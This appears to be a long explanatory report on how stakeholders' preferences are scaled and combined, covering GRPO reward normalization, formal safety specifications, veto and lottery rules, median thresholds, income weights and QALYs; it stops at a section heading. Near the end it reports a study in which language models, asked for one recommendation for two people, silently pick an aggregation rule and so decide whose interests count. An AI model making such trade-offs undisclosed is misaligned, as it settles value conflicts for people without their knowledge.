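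The change was meant to improve training, not to ensure equal say. With two sampled responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage, 0.71, whether it passes one more test than the other or two more. Standardizing each reward separately gives 0.71 for one more test and 1.41 for two, so training has more information. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also notes that with two samples, GRPO's division by the standard deviation preserves only which response scored higher. Liu and colleagues report that separate standardization made training steadier and raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3 per cent. For a single reward, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains the division as a way to adjust the size of each training step automatically. Other developers have dropped the division. DeepSeek-V3.2,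 a Chinese language model, was trained with a version of GRPO that omits it, to avoid a bias related to how hard each question is.

These are sound reasons when the rewards are an engineer's own objectives and she can check whether the trained model does what she wanted. The method is just as easy to apply when each reward comes from a different group of people, but then it determines how much each group counts. One clear merit of using it this way is that no group could gain by using bigger numbers, because, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes, multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its standardized value.

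But it is the narrow kind of variance scaling, and the menu here is whatever responses the model happens to produce. If half of the responses in a group pass a test, the gap between passing and failing is 2 standard deviations. If 15 out of 16 pass, the gap is 4.1, and if all pass, the reward has no effect for that prompt. If residents' reward for quiet drone routes worked this way, their weight would double as the system learned to respect their wishes and vanish whenever every sampled route respected them, even though their preferences had not changed.

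A developer can multiply one standardized reward by 2 and another by 1, but Liu and colleagues found that models often optimize for whichever reward is easier, regardless of the weights. Counting the easier reward only once the more important one has reached a threshold worked better. Later projects have adopted the basic method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a system that searches for information before it answers.

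Some researchers state their scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's preferences by a list of weights on features of an outcome, rescales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, and averages the lists. According to an appendix, adding up preferences requires a common normalization, and one could instead make each person's weights sum to 1.

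Requiring each stakeholder's weights to sum to 1, instead of scaling them to length 1, can reverse a decision. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about urgency, and another cares equally about urgency and three other features. Under the length rule, the first puts a weight of 1 on urgency and the second puts 0.5 on each of the four features. Under the sum rule, the first stakeholder's weight stays at 1, but the second's weights fall to 0.25 each. Suppose also that one policy is better on urgency by 0.8, and another is better on each of the other three features by 1. Adding both stakeholders' scores, the urgent policy loses under the length rule, with 1.2 against 1.5, and wins under the sum rule, with 1.0 against 0.75. The appendix names the rule it uses, so a doctor or patient who disagreed with the result would at least know which rule to question.

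## Combining stakeholders' demands in formal safety specifications

A reward model encourages some behaviour and discourages the rest, but it doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within stated limits. Some researchers want proof that it will. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least gives a reliable upper bound on the chance that the system doesn't meet it.

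Suppose the city wants such a guarantee for its drone controller, and the specification requires the chance of waking any given household to stay below 1 per cent a night. Residents can trust a proof of this as much as they trust the world model. But the city could have set the limit at 5 per cent, and a proof that the controller meets it would be just as valid. Neither proof covers how anyone weighed residents' sleep against patients' medicine.

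Engineers call the proof that a system meets its specification *verification*, and they call checking that it is the right system to build *validation*. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this distinction in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 people. They call disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but note that institutions manage it by methods people accept, such as voting. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that collective deliberation should ideally settle the specification. If people still disagree afterward, someone has to combine their demands.

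### What ARIA asked for

David Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, the £59 million British programme that has paid for much of the recent work on this problem. Its October 2024 call offered £3.4 million to two to six teams for up to 18 months. Besides bargaining and voting methods, ARIA wanted ways for groups to deliberate about acceptable risk thresholds. One suggestion was to combine *reach-avoid* specifications, which list the states a system must reach and those it must avoid, into a single function that scores whole trajectories, or courses of events. Another was to find out what *societal risk curves* people would accept. The nuclear and aviation industries use these curves to set how often accidents that kill a given number of people may happen.

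Markus Brill leads one of the six teams that ARIA funded. His team uses voting theory to study how to combine people's views on acceptable risk thresholds and safety conditions.

The programme has since changed direction. It had set aside £18 million for a team to develop machine learning for the scheme, but ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it dropped the plan because many of the capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA's revised plan of May 2026 still lists preference aggregation as an open problem, including cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. As of early December 2026, the only open call on ARIA's programme page is for cybersecurity. The 2024 call had announced a further £1 million for evaluating effects on society, to come around late 2026. The programme is due to finish at the end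 of 2027.

### A limit is also a scale

Specifications usually state demands as limits. This is an extreme way to scale preferences, because a demand has no weight while its limit is met and unlimited weight when the limit would be exceeded. Suppose one flight plan has a 0.9 per cent chance of waking each household and delivers urgent medicine in 60 minutes, while another has a 1.1 per cent chance and delivers it in 10. With a limit of 1 per cent, the controller must use the slower plan, however many patients the faster one would save. Yet the limit gives the controller no reason to prefer a 0.1 per cent chance of waking people to a 0.9 per cent chance. If every group can add its own limit, each group can veto a plan.

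Sometimes we want a veto, for instance when Nadia's ventilator and Owen's lobby light compete for power. But a specification gives the same protection to any demand written as a limit, including a shop owner's demand that parcels arrive by nine.

Limits also reduce everyone's preferences to two levels, the shape that range normalization favours. A form that offers only the answers "acceptable" and "not acceptable" therefore records the same exaggeration that gives people an advantage under range normalization, even if the person filling it in had no wish to exaggerate.

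The result depends on how the engineers combine the groups' answers. They could score a trajectory by adding up the chances that it meets each group's specification. Each group's score then runs from 0 to 1, so this is relative utilitarianism applied to two-level preferences, and a large enough gain to others can still outweigh one group's failure. If the engineers instead require the controller to meet every specification, no gain to others can outweigh that failure. A group that calls its wish a safety requirement then has a large advantage over one that calls the same wish a preference.

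### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

One way to limit vetoes is to ration them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brill's project, studies *collective consent*. Each person scores every option and sets a threshold above which an option is acceptable to them. The result is a list of the options that society consents to, which may include all of them or none. Someone else later chooses from the list.

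Dong and colleagues give three reasons for leaving an option off: too few people accept it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Their basic rule for protecting minorities, the *disapproval veto core*, lets a group S block an option c if every member finds c unacceptable and

share of the menu that all of S prefer to c > 1 − (size of S / number of people).

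A third of the population can therefore block an option if they all reject it and all prefer more than two thirds of the menu to it. This veto rule is provably equivalent to a game in which everyone has the same small budget to spend on excluding options.

The aggregation rule uses only the order of each person's scores and which options pass the threshold, so it needs no common unit of utility. But the equal budgets still imply a comparison between people, measured in shares of the menu. In the drone example, suppose each group accepts a rule that scores at least 0.5 on its own 0-to-1 scale. Shop owners reject C, the rule that allows only medical flights, and prefer the other three rules to it. Those three make up 75 per cent of the menu, so shop owners block C, although they score A at only 0.1 and D at 0.05. Patients find A, B and D equally useless but can block none of them, because the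 only rule they prefer is C, which is just 25 per cent of the menu.

So the minority with the most urgent need loses its rule to a group that hardly cares. Without D, C would survive, because shop owners would prefer exactly two thirds of the menu to it, which isn't quite enough to rule it out. What happens to the patients again depends on an option, D, that nobody prefers to A.

Under the disapproval veto core, an option can also gain consent when most people reject it. Dong and colleagues correct this with the *approval-weighted veto core*, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by the whole population. If 30 per cent of people reject an option and the rest accept it, the blocking power of those who reject it rises from 30 per cent of the menu to 30/70, or 43 per cent. Any majority that rejects an option can block it. Doubling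 everyone's veto budget would also let majorities block options, but it would double the power of very small groups, and an option could gain consent because more people who reject it joined the vote.

| Rule for consent | Drone rules allowed |
|---|---|
| Disapproval veto core | A, B, D |
| Disapproval veto core, D deleted | A, B, C |
| Approval-weighted veto core | none |
| Approval-weighted veto core, if shop owners accept any score of 0.05 or more | A, D |

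In the last two rows, the shop owners' scores are the same, and only their willingness to call a poor option acceptable has changed. Residents get quiet nights if the owners are easygoing, but the city has no usable rule if they hold out. Such a threshold mixes how bad an outcome is for someone, how much they have learned to put up with, and how hard they are bargaining. The paper assumes that people report their thresholds truthfully and leaves the incentive to lie for later work.

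The researchers tested their rules on five sets of preferences. In one, annotators ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag answers as unacceptable. The others concern political elections, kidney allocation, dilemmas for self-driving cars, and simulated voters. A plain majority threshold allowed an option that a minority could have blocked within its ordinary veto budget for 50 of the 319 prompts and in 37 of the 60 kidney cases. A version of relative utilitarianism did so for 12 prompts and in 27 kidney cases. The disapproval veto core never allowed such an option, but in all nine elections and all 60 kidney cases it allowed one that fewer than half of the people accepted. The approval-weighted rule never allowed either kind of option.

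That last result follows from the rule's definition, so no data could have contradicted it. The failures of the other rules are more informative, because they show that conflicts between majorities and minorities aren't confined to contrived examples. However, how often these rules fail depends on the thresholds, some of which the researchers had to invent. In the kidney data, they treated a recipient as acceptable to a respondent if that respondent's weights gave the recipient a score above zero. In the self-driving data, each "voter" is a country, and in half of the tests the researchers had it accept its top 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies. They also chose a scale, assuming in an appendix that utilities run from 0 to 1 "for ease of threshold choice", which matters for the relative utilitarian rule.

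Of the 319 prompts, 175 had at least one answer that everyone accepted. For 132 of those, the approval-weighted rule still let through answers that someone had rejected. The paper therefore adds a final step that compares the surviving options in pairs by majority and removes the weaker ones. With this step, an option that somebody rejects never survives alongside one that everybody accepts.

The veto rules are useful in practice because they show which group is responsible for each exclusion. The city could tell patients that shop owners had blocked C, and patients could then ask whether a difference of 0.05 or 0.1 on the shop owners' own scale is a good enough reason. A sum of normalized scores doesn't provide this explanation unless someone works out the weights.

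### Lotteries that everyone accepts

In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, also funded by ARIA, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) keep everyone's veto but allow lotteries over the options, such as sending 90 per cent of requests to a capable but riskier AI model and 10 per cent to a safer one. Each person accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches their threshold. In one of the paper's examples, none of three options is acceptable to all three people, but they all accept a lottery that picks the options with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 per cent.

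The computer proposes a lottery and asks people in turn whether they accept it, so nobody has to fill in a table of utilities. When someone refuses, the computer finds that person's limit by offering mixtures of an option they accept and one they reject, and narrowing down where their answer changes. It then proposes a lottery that meets every limit found so far. This continues until everyone accepts or the known limits contradict one another. Often most people need to answer only a few questions, because a few demanding people determine what is possible.

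Choo and colleagues say that unanimity requires no interpersonal comparison of utility. This is right in a narrow sense, because rescaling a person's utilities and threshold together doesn't change which lotteries they accept. But each person's threshold limits how much everyone else can have. In the drone case, suppose each group's threshold is a percentage of the way from its worst rule to its best. The highest equal threshold that a lottery can satisfy for all three groups is 34.5 per cent, which gives the same lottery as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If residents insist on 60 per cent, shop owners and patients can have at most 23 per cent each. When no lottery can meet all three thresholds, somebody has to decide who should lower theirs, and that means deciding whose gain matters more.

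The paper suggests that people may judge acceptability against a reference point, such as the current system. Using the current system as the reference point makes it the fallback, so whichever group it suits can block any change, as in bargaining.

When no lottery satisfies everyone, Choo and colleagues conclude that the available options are inadequate and that engineers should add safer ones. This is often the best response. Quieter drones might satisfy both residents and patients, but nobody would have a reason to design them if a formula always picked a winner from the existing options. The method can also identify a small group of people, no larger than the number of options, whose demands are enough to prove the conflict. But new drones take time to build, and someone has to decide which flights to allow in the meantime.

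Even when unanimity is possible, many lotteries may be acceptable to everyone, so one must still be chosen. The paper's algorithm gives the first option on the list as much probability as everyone's thresholds allow, then the second, and so on. If all three drone thresholds are 30 per cent, residents have a 44 per cent chance of quiet nights when the list begins with A, but only 30 per cent when it begins with C, which gives patients 43 per cent. The researchers use this tie-break to make the mathematics work and do not claim that it is fair. In a real deployment, though, listing the options alphabetically would favour some stakeholders over others, as a weight would.

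Stakeholders can also unanimously accept a lottery without all accepting its result. A patient might agree to a 30 per cent chance of a rule that allows prompt medical flights because the alternative was no chance. If the city then draws A, she gets her worst rule. Drawing a new rule each night would spread the losses, but it would not help someone who has an emergency on a night when the drawn rule doesn't allow prompt flights.

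Requiring only some stakeholders to agree would not avoid comparisons between people either. If the city looked for the lottery that the most people accept, it would count every acceptance equally, however much each person had at stake. The paper shows that finding this lottery is also computationally hard, even for someone who knows everyone's utilities and thresholds.

### Taking the median limit

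The city could combine the groups' proposals into one limit instead of giving each group its own. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) consider how people could jointly set the conditions for deploying an AI system. For a numerical threshold, they recommend rules based on the median, the middle value when the proposals are sorted, because extreme or tactical proposals have little effect on it.

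Suppose residents want the nightly chance of waking a household capped at 1 per cent, patients at 4 per cent and shop owners at 10 per cent. The median is 4 per cent and the average is 5 per cent. If shop owners ask for 50 per cent instead, the average rises to about 18 per cent but the median stays at 4. With the median, no group has a veto, and a group that wants the limit as close as possible to its own figure gains nothing by exaggerating.

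The median uses only the order of the proposals, so it needs no scale for utility. But it also minimizes the total distance from the proposals, so choosing it treats each percentage point above or below a stakeholder's proposal as equally bad for every stakeholder. The result would be the same even if patients would die under a limit of 1 per cent and residents would be only mildly annoyed by one of 4 per cent. The median happens to suit patients here because their proposal lies in the middle.

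The result also depends on who is asked. If a panel has ten members from each group, the median is 4 per cent, but if the organizers recruit 11 more residents, residents hold 21 of the 41 seats and the median falls to 1 per cent. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should have, and say that people should settle these questions democratically as well. That is reasonable, but someone would still have to decide who can vote on the panel's membership.

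Most specifications contain several limits, and taking the median of each separately can fail badly. Suppose the city must set monthly caps on wake-ups per street, late medicines and late parcels. Its drones can keep any two of these down to 1, but only if the third is allowed to rise to 10.

| Proposed cap | Wake-ups | Late medicines | Late parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Patients | 10 | 1 | 1 |
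| Shop owners | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Median | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The drones can meet each group's proposal, but not the specification formed from the medians. A verifier could prove that no controller satisfies it, and the city would again have to decide which group should give way. Bachmann and colleagues describe choosing metrics and thresholds together, ideally with fairness guarantees, as an open problem and say they know of no earlier work on it.

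## Published weights in public policy: income and health

Governments were choosing between groups with competing interests long before anyone wrote specifications for drones. A ministry that builds a road or pays for a drug helps some people more than others. In two fields, officials and researchers have published the numbers they use to compare the people affected. Cost-benefit analysts can weight each dollar by the income of the person who gains or loses it, and health economists score each year of life by how healthy the person is during that year. Organized groups have opposed both practices.

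### Counting every dollar equally

*Cost-benefit analysis* adds up what a policy is worth to everyone it affects, measured by what each person would pay to get it or avoid it. Suppose households with twice the median income would each pay $100 a month for night drone flights, while households with half the median would each pay $30 a month to avoid the noise. If there are equally many of both, the flights produce a net gain of $70 a month for every pair of one richer and one poorer household, so they pass the cost-benefit test.

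Adding the dollars in this calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both households. That is an interpersonal comparison, even though nobody seems to have judged whose gain matters more. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies how to do these analyses. In *Circular A-94* (2023), its guidance on spending programmes, OMB acknowledged that analysts often make this assumption.

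A traditional defence of the plain sum is that if the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. OMB's *Draft Circular A-4 Preamble*, a companion to its 2023 proposal on regulations, answers that this would require a costless system of taxes and payments, which is unlikely ever to exist. Without such a system, the households on half the median income would bear the noise and receive no compensation.

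Income weights replace the equal dollar with a formula:

weight = (median income / group's income)^ε

The exponent ε is the *elasticity of marginal utility*. If someone's income rises by 1 per cent, an extra dollar is worth about ε per cent less to them. OMB's default in 2023 was 1.4. At that value, a dollar to someone on half the median income counts 2^1.4 = 2.64 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median, and a dollar to someone on twice the median counts 0.38 times as much.

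| ε | Weight at half the median | Weight at twice the median | Net value of the flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +$70 |
| 0.87 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | −$33 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 | −$41 |

One clear advantage of these weights over the normalizations is that they don't depend on which options are on the menu. They stay the same if an official adds a worse copy of an existing option. They also take into account how much people care. If Nadia and Owen have the same income, she will pay far more for her ventilator than he will for a lit lobby, so she gets the battery.

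However, the formula relies on the inference about rich and poor that Robbins attacked. It also assumes that any two people with the same income benefit equally from an extra dollar, so it gives a patient who has to run expensive equipment the same weight as a healthy neighbour who earns as much.

### Where the 1.4 came from

OMB based its default on nine studies. Some estimated ε from how people deal with risk, others from how they shift spending between years, how reported happiness varies with income, or how much more people will pay to avoid a risk of death as they get richer. The estimates ran from about 0.5 to 4, and their simple average was 1.4.

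OMB admitted that a different selection of studies would give a different average, and it asked the public which other studies it should consider. The average falls to 1.1 without one study of the stock market, which put ε between 3 and 4, and rises to 1.6 without the two lowest estimates. Three of the nine studies put ε below 0.87, and the drone flights would pass under any of those three estimates.

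More studies would not remove Robbins's difficulty. A person's insurance choices show how she compares her own gains at different levels of wealth, but not how her gains compare with her neighbour's. Happiness surveys allow comparisons between people on different incomes only if a given answer means the same thing from everyone.

### The American reversal and the British rule

OMB first issued Circular A-4, its guidance on regulations, in September 2003. It told agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, so that decision makers could consider this alongside efficiency. Agencies mostly didn't do this. One study that OMB cited found that none of 24 major rules reported net benefits for different groups.

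The November 2023 revision allowed agencies to use income weights but did not require them. Under the matching rules in *Circular A-94*, an agency could present the weighted total as its main estimate or as an additional one. OMB also allowed agencies to use a single value for preventing a death, whatever the income of the people at risk. It urged caution about combining that value with income weights, since a single value already keeps richer people's lives from counting for more.

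The weights did not last long. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). That April, OMB director Russell Vought revoked the new guidance on spending and restored the 1992 text (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). John Graham and Noe, who both worked in OMB's regulatory office under George W. Bush, expect some of the Biden administration's innovations to return, perhaps in modified form (*Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, 2026).

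Britain has kept its weights, which appear in *The Green Book (2026)*, the Treasury's guidance for public spending. The guidance uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.3, after adjusting household incomes for the number of people they support. Analysts who apply the weights must show the weighted and unweighted results side by side. For the drone flights, a minister would see a gain of $70 next to a loss of $33 and would know that the weights caused the difference.

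The Treasury also asks analysts to report *switching values*, the points at which a changed assumption would stop the preferred option from being good value. The 0.87 in the table is one. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the 2026 edition's stronger encouragement to use the weights, and described the old guidance as too long and complex for "mere mortals". The change looks modest, though, because the new edition adds no major guidance on effects across groups and places, according to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*.

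### Who objected to income weights

Business groups and many of the economists who do cost-benefit analysis opposed the American weights. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others asked OMB to withdraw the draft and limit itself to objective, technical updates. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights in a joint letter. The economist Kip Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 peer review comments and guidance for future revisions*, called them the most problematic part of the new circular because they would move cost-benefit analysis away from testing efficiency.

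Howard Beales argued in a comment published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) that analysis should inform decisions, but that the revision built policy choices into the analysis and so "cloaks policy judgments" as science. His complaint is fair if an agency reports only a weighted total. It applies equally to an unweighted total, because giving everyone a weight of 1 is also a policy judgement and is harder to notice. Printing both totals, as the British do, addresses the complaint better than dropping the weights.

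A different objection is that cash helps poor people more cheaply. Suppose a flood wall costs taxpayers on the median income $200 and prevents $100 of damage to a household on half the median. Weighted at 2.64, the benefit is $264, so the wall passes a cost-benefit test. But if the taxpayers gave the household $150 instead, the household would be $50 better off than with the wall, and the taxpayers would save $50. This is a good argument if the government will really hand over the cash, but not if the only alternative to the wall is doing nothing.

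Supporters answered that the old method hid losses. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank, gave the example of a 2019 proposal to restrict food assistance. The analysis of that proposal recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from the recipients to the government, so they didn't appear among the costs. After the weights were withdrawn, Equitable Growth defended them again in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), arguing that they make a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. That is true only if the exponent is right and people with the same income gain equally from an extra dollar.

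### Years of life on a scale from 0 to 1

*Quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a score for the person's health, where death scores 0 and full health scores 1. Ten years at a score of 0.5 make 5 QALYs. Analysts judge whether a treatment is worth its cost by dividing that cost by the QALYs the treatment adds.

Everyone's scale has the same length, as in range normalization, but its endpoints are two fixed states instead of each person's own worst and best options. This solves one problem with the case of the last battery, which Owen lost to Nadia because he could imagine worse torments than she could. If death scores 0 and the best life scores 1 for both of them, life on a ventilator scores 0.5 for both and they tie.

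But the scale works against Nadia when the other person is healthy. Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug that could give Nadia ten more years on her ventilator or a neighbour in full health six more years.

| | Extra years | Health score | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Neighbour | 6 | 1 | **6** |

The neighbour gets the drug, although Nadia would live four years longer with it. The score also affects what an insurer will pay. With a limit of $100,000 per QALY, an insurer would pay up to $1 million for ten extra years for someone in full health and up to $500,000 for Nadia.

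Disability advocates make two objections, which need different answers. One is that the scores are wrong. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) points out in *Pharmaceutical Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) that the scores come from surveys of the general public, and that disabled people's quality of life is typically much better than others suppose. If Nadia's life really rates 0.9, the drug gives her 9 QALYs and she should get it. Better surveys could correct the scores.

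The other objection is that even an accurate score should not decide whose life to extend. In a resolution opposing QALYs, the National Council on Independent Living (NCIL) objects that they count a year of disabled life for less than a year of nondisabled life. Suppose Nadia honestly scores her life at 0.5, meaning that she would accept a 50 per cent risk of death for a cure. She has compared only lives that she might lead herself, so her answer doesn't imply that one year of her healthy neighbour's life is worth two of hers. That conclusion also requires the premises that going from death to full health is worth the same to everyone and that the hospital should maximize the total, and no health survey can establish the second premise.

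### Replies, alternatives and the law

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, defended the QALY when the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, recommended against it in 2019. ICER agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness to discriminate against disabled people, but argued that abandoning measures of quality of life would "reject patients' lived experience". This argument is right about treatments that improve life without extending it. If a new ventilator raised Nadia's score from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years, she would gain 2 QALYs, whereas a count of extra years would show no benefit. But the argument only weakly answers the second objection, because one can measure how a treatment improves Nadia's quality of life without discounting the years it adds.

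ICER has also developed an alternative, the *equal value of life years gained* (evLYG), which counts an added year the same whoever lives it. Nadia then scores higher than her neighbour, 10 to 6. But if a second drug gave her the same ten years and also freed her from the ventilator during them, it would score 10 QALYs to the first drug's 5. The evLYG would rate the two drugs equally, although Nadia would prefer the second. Counting every patient's added years equally can therefore miss a difference in quality of life that matters to all of them.

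The council favours *multi-criteria decision analysis*, which scores a treatment on several criteria and combines the scores. Its chairman, Andrés Gallegos (2021), proposed it in *NCD letter to CBO on reliance on the QALY* and argued that analysts can use it without discriminating. They can, but somebody has to choose a weight for each criterion, so the dispute would be about several numbers instead of one.

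US law limits how public programmes may use QALYs. According to NCIL, federal authorities found in the 1990s that Oregon's plan to use them in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the programme for older and some disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage. Israel and van Geertruyden report in *It is time to let go of the QALYs legacy of discrimination* that the council asked Congress to go further and prohibit both programmes from using QALYs. In a letter signed by the American Association of Kidney Patients (AAKP), patient groups argue that coverage limits based on QALYs already breach Section 1557 of the 2010 Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes. This is the groups' interpretation of the law, not a court ruling.

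### What made contest possible

Opponents could dispute the income weights more easily because OMB had published a number. It had to produce nine studies to support 1.4, and critics could recalculate the average. The 2003 guidance counted every dollar equally, which amounts to a weight of 1, but nobody had to produce studies to support it. Withdrawing the weights removed the published number, although analysts still had to compare one person's dollars with another's.

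The numbers also had known authors. In February 2021 the Congressional Budget Office published a working paper on a model of drug price negotiations. Two months later Gallegos wrote to object to its use of QALYs, citing the page. He could do that because the office had described the model and published it under its own name.

OMB also invited public comments on its proposal in April 2023, and it published its responses to them and to its peer reviewers with the final version. Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* found that OMB raised its default discount rate from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent between the two versions but kept its recommendations on weighting. The comment process made OMB give its reasons in writing, but the weights were removed only under a new president. Objectors can also go to court. Graham and Noe describe judges striking down regulations whose benefits bore no reasonable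 relation to their costs, and the weights could decide such a case if they determine which is larger.

Finally, disabled people, who stood to lose from the QALY, had national groups that could recognize it as a threat. One of them, Not Dead Yet, joined more than 80 others in opposing it, though the group found one research institute's draft principles almost too complex to deal with in the time it had. Income weights had a narrower audience. Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost benefit analysis guidelines* called Circular A-4 "obscure but highly influential" and noted that its revision was not front-page news. Households on half the median income had probably never heard of the exponent that lobbyists, think tanks and economists could contest.

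Of these conditions, organized losers seem to matter most for starting a dispute, and a formal route seems to matter most for getting an answer. The aggregated rules used in AI meet these conditions unevenly.

| | Income weights, US 2023 | QALYs, US | Pooled reward model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1.4 | A score for each health state | None for each group | The limit, such as 1% |
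| Known author | OMB | Named agencies and institutes | The developer, often through default settings | Whoever sets the limit |
| Formal route | Public comment, courts | Discrimination law, comments | Usually none | Only if the city provides one |
| Organized losers | Business groups | Disability groups | Rarely | Possible, if groups know the limit |

Weights are hardest to dispute in the pooled reward model, because there is no single figure to challenge. A group's weight depends on how many annotators it supplied, how consistently they chose and which responses the developers sampled. If doctors' preferences overrode those of patients, the patients could not tell from the finished system that the two had conflicted. Standardizing each reward by its spread at least follows a published formula, but the resulting weights change from one prompt to the next. The heart transplant researchers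 did better because they stated their scaling rule, though a patient who challenged it would have no right to an answer.

A safety specification comes closest, because residents and patients can both understand a 1 per cent limit on waking a household. The city could also borrow the Treasury's switching values to show how it weighed sleep against medicine. Under range scaling, rule A beats B and C, but B overtakes A if going from the worst rule to the best counts for more than 1.11 times as much for shop owners as for residents. C overtakes A if the same step counts for more than 1.10 times as much for patients as for each of the other two groups. If the city printed those two figures beside the rule, shop owners and patients would know how little extra weight they had to argue for.

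## Can people without technical training contest a scaling choice?

Printing two figures beside a drone rule helps only people who understand them. Most residents, shop owners and patients won't have heard of normalization, but they know what it is like to lose sleep or receive medicine late. To contest a scale, they need someone to describe it in terms they can check against that experience.

### Three kinds of concealment

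A scaling choice is easiest to miss when nobody states it. For example, the standard formula for fitting a reward model treats all annotators as equally consistent, and a developer can use it without writing down that assumption or even thinking about it.

Sometimes the scaling choice is recorded only in code or a formula. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* mentions in an appendix full of symbols that averaging people's weights requires a common scale. The main text just calls averaging "very natural". A patient waiting for a heart, unlike another researcher, probably won't find the appendix.

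A scale can also be published in plain words without revealing how it affects each group. The city might announce that every group's worst rule scores 0, its best scores 1, and the highest total wins. The announcement wouldn't tell patients that they lose under this scale and would win under another. Good overall results can similarly hide errors about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an invented example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, and in the second, 20 per cent do. A model that predicts 20 per cent for the first group and 80 per cent for the second is badly wrong about both, yet its overall figure of 50 per cent is exactly right.

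In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a similar loss in real safety data for language models. Annotators' judgements varied with combinations of their demographic traits, and existing ways of merging the labels erased those differences.

Fixing one kind of concealment can leave another in place. If the city publishes its source code, it discloses the scale, but most residents learn nothing. If it then translates the code into plain English, they learn the rule but still don't know who gains from it.

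### Does an unnoticed default deceive anyone?

Residents can't dispute a scaling choice that they don't know anyone made, whether the engineer hid the scale or never thought about it. If she left the software's default setting alone without thinking about it, a developer might reply that she concealed nothing. That is a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, because concealing something normally requires knowing it and keeping it from others.

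*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot settle conflicts over what an AI system should do. It treats dissent as feedback that the people affected reject the current specification. People cannot dissent from a default they don't notice, so a bad default may last longer than a bad decision that an official announced and had to defend.

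Current language models make such choices by default. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. In 1,200 of the cases, two well-known rules disagreed. One adds up the ratings. The other, called *least misery*, picks the option whose lower rating is highest. This is one of the cases:

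| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

When the request didn't mention how to combine the ratings, GPT recommended an option straight away in 93 per cent of the 1,200 cases, Qwen in 96 per cent and Claude in 98 per cent. In the case above, when the user explicitly left the method to the model, GPT and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D.

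Du compared rules, not scales, but here changing the scale alone would change the result. If we rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, D totals 1.29 and C totals 1.25, so D wins even when we add the ratings. Using a model that adds up the raw ratings therefore means choosing both the rule and the scale for these people.

A user couldn't simply look up what each model does, either. GPT's recommendations matched the highest total in 96 per cent of cases with made-up ratings, but in only 56 per cent with real film ratings. Repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation 8 per cent of the time for GPT, 10 per cent for Qwen and 20 per cent for Claude. These figures don't show whether any developer intended this behaviour.

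The models behaved very differently when the user said that the model should not decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, making only one recommendation in 3,600 responses to the conflict cases. Otherwise they almost always explained which option each method led to and asked which method to use. When both people had the same favourite, the models mostly just recommended it. So the models can disclose the choice when it matters, but only for a user who already knows there is a choice to ask about.

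Even then, only one of the two people, the user, gets to answer the model's question. In the table, the user would gain 3 points by choosing D over C, and the other person would lose 5, so the user will probably choose D.

### Printing the formula

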